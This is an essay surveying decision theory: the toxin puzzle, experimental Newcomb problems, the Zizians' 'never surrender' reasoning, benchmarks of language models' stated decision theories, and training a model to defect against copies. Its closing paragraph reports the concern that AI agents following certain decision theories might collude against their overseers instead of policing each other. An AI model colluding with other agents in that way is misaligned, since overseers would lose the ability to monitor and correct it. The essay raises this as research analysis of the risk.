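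By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make her ill. She can foresee this at midnight. If she is sure she won't drink it, it is hard to see how she could intend to.

The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, except that she has promised nothing and owes nobody any gratitude, so it is a purer test of whether resolving is enough. She could hire someone to force her to drink, but then he, not her resolution, would make her do it.

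Philosophers disagree about what stops her from forming the intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019) explains in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that they usually look for metaphysical or rational limits on the intentions people can form by deliberating. If forming the intention is merely irrational, someone willing to be irrational could still form it, but if it is impossible, she can't make the great commitment in cases like this, however useful it would be.

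Gauthier and McClennen instead link the rationality of forming an intention to the rationality of carrying it out, so she might be able to drink the toxin rationally. Mele (1996) criticises both in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

What FDT recommends here depends on human psychology. Let a be the probability that someone who would drink the toxin after being paid manages to form the intention, and let b be the same probability for someone who would not drink it. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the two policies are worth:

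Drink if paid: a × $990,000

Don't drink: b × $1,000,000

Drinking is the better policy only if b is less than 99% of a. If people could easily form the intention and then change their minds, under FDT they should do that. The case for drinking depends on people being unable to fool themselves about what they will do tomorrow.

The example of getting up early is only weak evidence that people can bind themselves in this way, because someone who has resolved to get up usually still has a reason to when the alarm rings. If she then learns that her train is cancelled, she will probably go back to sleep. To keep the great commitment, she would have to get up anyway. The proposal leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone could keep the commitment when doing so would kill them, as in Bomb.

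### Newcomb's problem for real money

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a small version of Newcomb's problem, mostly for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B if it predicted they would take only that box. They told others that a random device had determined the contents. No AI had actually predicted anything, and the researchers told participants nothing about its supposed accuracy.

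In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people in the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and about 15% with the random device. No decision theory recommends giving up a dollar when a random device has filled the box. Some people in the AI groups presumably took only Box B for the same reasons as people in the random groups, such as inattention or a taste for gambling.

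Naito and Shirado suggest that the prediction moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. If p is the AI's accuracy, EDT values the options as follows:

One-boxing: 3p

Two-boxing: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

So EDT recommends one-boxing only if p is greater than 2/3, a much higher threshold than in the usual version of the problem. After choosing, participants in the second experiment estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% or 63% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Some one-boxers may have given estimates above the threshold, and people may be bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. But a typical one-boxer doesn't seem to have done what EDT recommends given her own estimate.

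Another experiment repeated the choice five times. For some participants, the AI always "predicted" two-boxing, so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 31% of them still took only Box B. Few decision theories, if any, would recommend this to someone who had already opened several empty boxes.

Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with their choices in the first two experiments, though these beliefs might seem relevant to whether a machine can predict what someone will do. Naito and Shirado did not ask which decision theory people accepted. To test whether accepting a theory changes behaviour, a researcher could randomly assign people to learn different theories and then offer them choices with money at stake.

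Such an experiment could use a real predictor. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports predicting people's decisions from their mouse movements with 73% accuracy. That accuracy is more than enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing with Newcomb's original ratio of prizes. FDT's recommendation is less clear, because the movements might depend on the participant's reasoning about the choice or on an unrelated habit.

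Real tests also bring in motives that the thought experiment leaves out. *Operationalizing Newcomb's Problem* proposes a version in which a psychologist tests people and fills an envelope before they choose. A commenter asked whether the choice would then be about honesty rather than payoffs. The reply was that personal ethics do tend to "creep in", as they do in real prisoner's dilemmas.

### "Never surrender"

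The Zizians, a small group around a blogger who calls herself Ziz, are the best-known case of harmful conduct being blamed on TDT or FDT. Mojave's *The Zizians*, which warns readers against joining the group, describes FDT as the theoretical basis for its members' social conduct. According to Mojave, they think it is never valid to surrender, because giving in is a strategy that invites coercion, while fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting.

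Mojave's example is a 2019 protest at a reunion organised by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Five masked people in black robes occupied the venue, and the police responded as they would to a mass shooting. Eyewitnesses said the protesters screamed at the officers who surrounded them. The protesters turned out to be unarmed, and police arrested four of them. Mojave mentions a felony conspiracy charge, but a charge does not establish what anyone did or why.

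Mojave thinks never-surrender reasoning was probably an important reason the protesters screamed at the police, but admits that this is speculation. The passages Mojave quotes from Ziz's blog and the protesters' leaflet are about animals, punishment and the meaning of "good", and none of them gives the argument against surrendering. Angry or frightened people may also scream at the police without a theory. Online commenters have offered the same explanation for later confrontations with police, but they too are inferring motives from behaviour.

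FDT recommends refusing to surrender, as it recommends refusing blackmail, only if the other side is likely enough to foresee the refusal and back down because of it. Police who think they are dealing with a mass shooting don't first predict whether the people inside would resist, and they would be very unlikely to leave if they expected resistance. They also have a strong reason not to let resistance succeed, since they will have to arrest other people later. FDT therefore recommends cooperating with them, as CDT does. Mojave similarly criticizes the group for applying its rule without considering which side is more powerful.

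But a mistake about deterrence can do more harm to someone who follows FDT. Suppose two people wrongly believe that a policy of fierce resistance will keep the police away. When the police come anyway, the one who follows CDT can see that deterrence has failed this time, and she will give up unless fighting would bring some later benefit. The one who follows FDT may keep fighting, because she judges the policy by how well she expected it to work before they came. She adopted the bad policy because of her false belief, but FDT recommends sticking to it even when it is no longer useful.

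Even if every member of the group had sincerely cited FDT, this would not show that the theory caused their conduct. People who already want to fight may be attracted to a theory that seems to justify fighting. Mojave also alleges that the group used sleep deprivation and encouraged recruits to leave their families and friends, either of which could affect how people behave. To separate these influences, we would need to compare the group with other people who accept the theory.

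Mojave counted at least nine people around Ziz who endorsed her ideas. In the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 726 chose one box. These figures can't measure the risk of accepting FDT, because many one-boxers don't accept it and nobody tracked what the 726 did afterwards. But if the theory alone led people to behave as Ziz's group did, we would expect to have heard of many more such groups.

### What language models say

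Language models are easier to study than people because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and can retrain it. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the set as DTBench. It has 407 questions with correct answers, which test whether a model understands such problems, and 130 about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

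More capable models tend to give answers more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld and colleagues with discovering this trend and notes that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7.

The trend does not show that these models prefer EDT to FDT, because few of the questions distinguish the two. Emery Cooper looked at the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and excluded those that were partly about something else. Of the 17 that remained, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 and different answers to only three, one of them just because the question mentions EDT by name.

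One of the excluded questions shows how difficult it is to measure attitudes. A programmer asks her AI assistant to check a program, and the assistant notices that the resulting agent will act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily agree that no warning is necessary.

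Some models are very consistent when asked directly which theory is correct. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. An informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that all the major models would take one box. It suggests that they may have learned this from online writers on decision theory, such as LessWrong users. If so, a model's hundred identical answers are not independent of one another, because they draw on the same texts.

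### What language models do

A model that says it accepts FDT may not choose as FDT recommends. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this sort of gap with a distinction borrowed from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in how it chooses when given concrete cases.

Kundu and colleagues tested the choices of nine models in a single prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

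Six of the models defected at a score of 0% and cooperated more as the score rose. Each began to cooperate every time at a score between 60% and 80%, and continued to do so at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

The six models' behaviour roughly fits a calculation that Kundu and colleagues propose. It treats the score as the probability that the other player would switch strategy along with the agent, which makes full cooperation the only stable outcome when the score exceeds 50%. The models' written reasoning also fits this calculation. They mostly wrote about maximising their own payoff and hardly ever about everyone's welfare, and they appealed more often to Hofstadter's superrationality as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini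 tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as in CDT.

A further test by Kundu and colleagues makes this harder to interpret. They told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Two players who get the same coin tosses are no more likely to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither EDT nor FDT gives them a reason to cooperate. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. They may have learned from how people talk that similarity goes with cooperation, and applied this without checking whether the similarity matters.

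Written reasoning can also mislead. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote while working together, and warns that such reasoning may justify a choice without having determined it. It also found that GPT-4.1-mini rarely decided to withhold help but did badly because it lacked the competence for the task, so someone who looked only at the results might have mistaken it for a defector.

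A model may cooperate often without having worked out a better theory. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Companies train their models differently, and some of this training may encourage cooperation without teaching any view about predictors or copies.

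### Training a model to defect

The Kimi experiment is more informative about how conduct and stated theory are connected, because the researchers changed the model's conduct and measured the theory it stated. They trained Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

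The researchers generated a group of answers to each prompt and gave every answer the average score it would earn against the others. Suppose 90% of the answers are to cooperate. The average scores are then:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

Defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The training reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so defection becomes more common, even though every copy gets 0 once they all defect.

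None of the prompts mentioned decision theory, but after training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The total number of EDT-only answers fell by about a third.

So a model can come to endorse a theory because its training rewarded the conduct that the theory recommends. Nobody gave Kimi a new argument for CDT, though it recognised the dilemmas and could produce the standard arguments itself. People may similarly adopt a principle that justifies what they already do, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that happens.

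After training, the theory Kimi endorsed depended on how the researchers put the question. It had never called cooperating with a copy irrational before training, but afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it still said no all 20 times. In its written reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself that LessWrong was right to consider cooperating rational.

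Defecting was not a clear sign of CDT in this experiment either. A model that knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, so EDT would also recommend defecting. One reader who prefers FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting here too.

### Whether bad effects count against a theory

If teaching people FDT made some of them reckless, that would be a good reason to be careful about teaching it, but it would not obviously be evidence that the theory is false. On Parfit's view, even a true theory can imply that people should stop following it.

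FDT's supporters can't rely on this reply alone, because they often recommend the theory by arguing that agents who adopt it do better. If they count the benefits of adopting it, they should also count the harms. They can reasonably exclude harms that come from misunderstanding the theory, such as the harm to someone who resists the police because she thinks FDT forbids surrender. But an agent who takes the left box in Bomb correctly follows FDT, so the comparison should include her death, along with whatever the same policy gains in other cases.

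Real people misjudge who can predict them, forget the conditions attached to their rules, and fail to keep resolutions. If the claim that FDT agents do better applies only to agents who make no such mistakes, it gives ordinary people little reason to expect that believing the theory would benefit them.

Developers of AI systems face this question in practice because training can influence which decision theory a system follows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some safety proposals rely on several AI agents policing each other, and that agents following certain decision theories might collude against their overseers instead. But the researchers who trained Kimi think CDT agents may be more likely to get into damaging conflicts with each other and may miss important ways to cooperate. A developer could think FDT is correct and still have good reason to train a system to follow a different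 theory.
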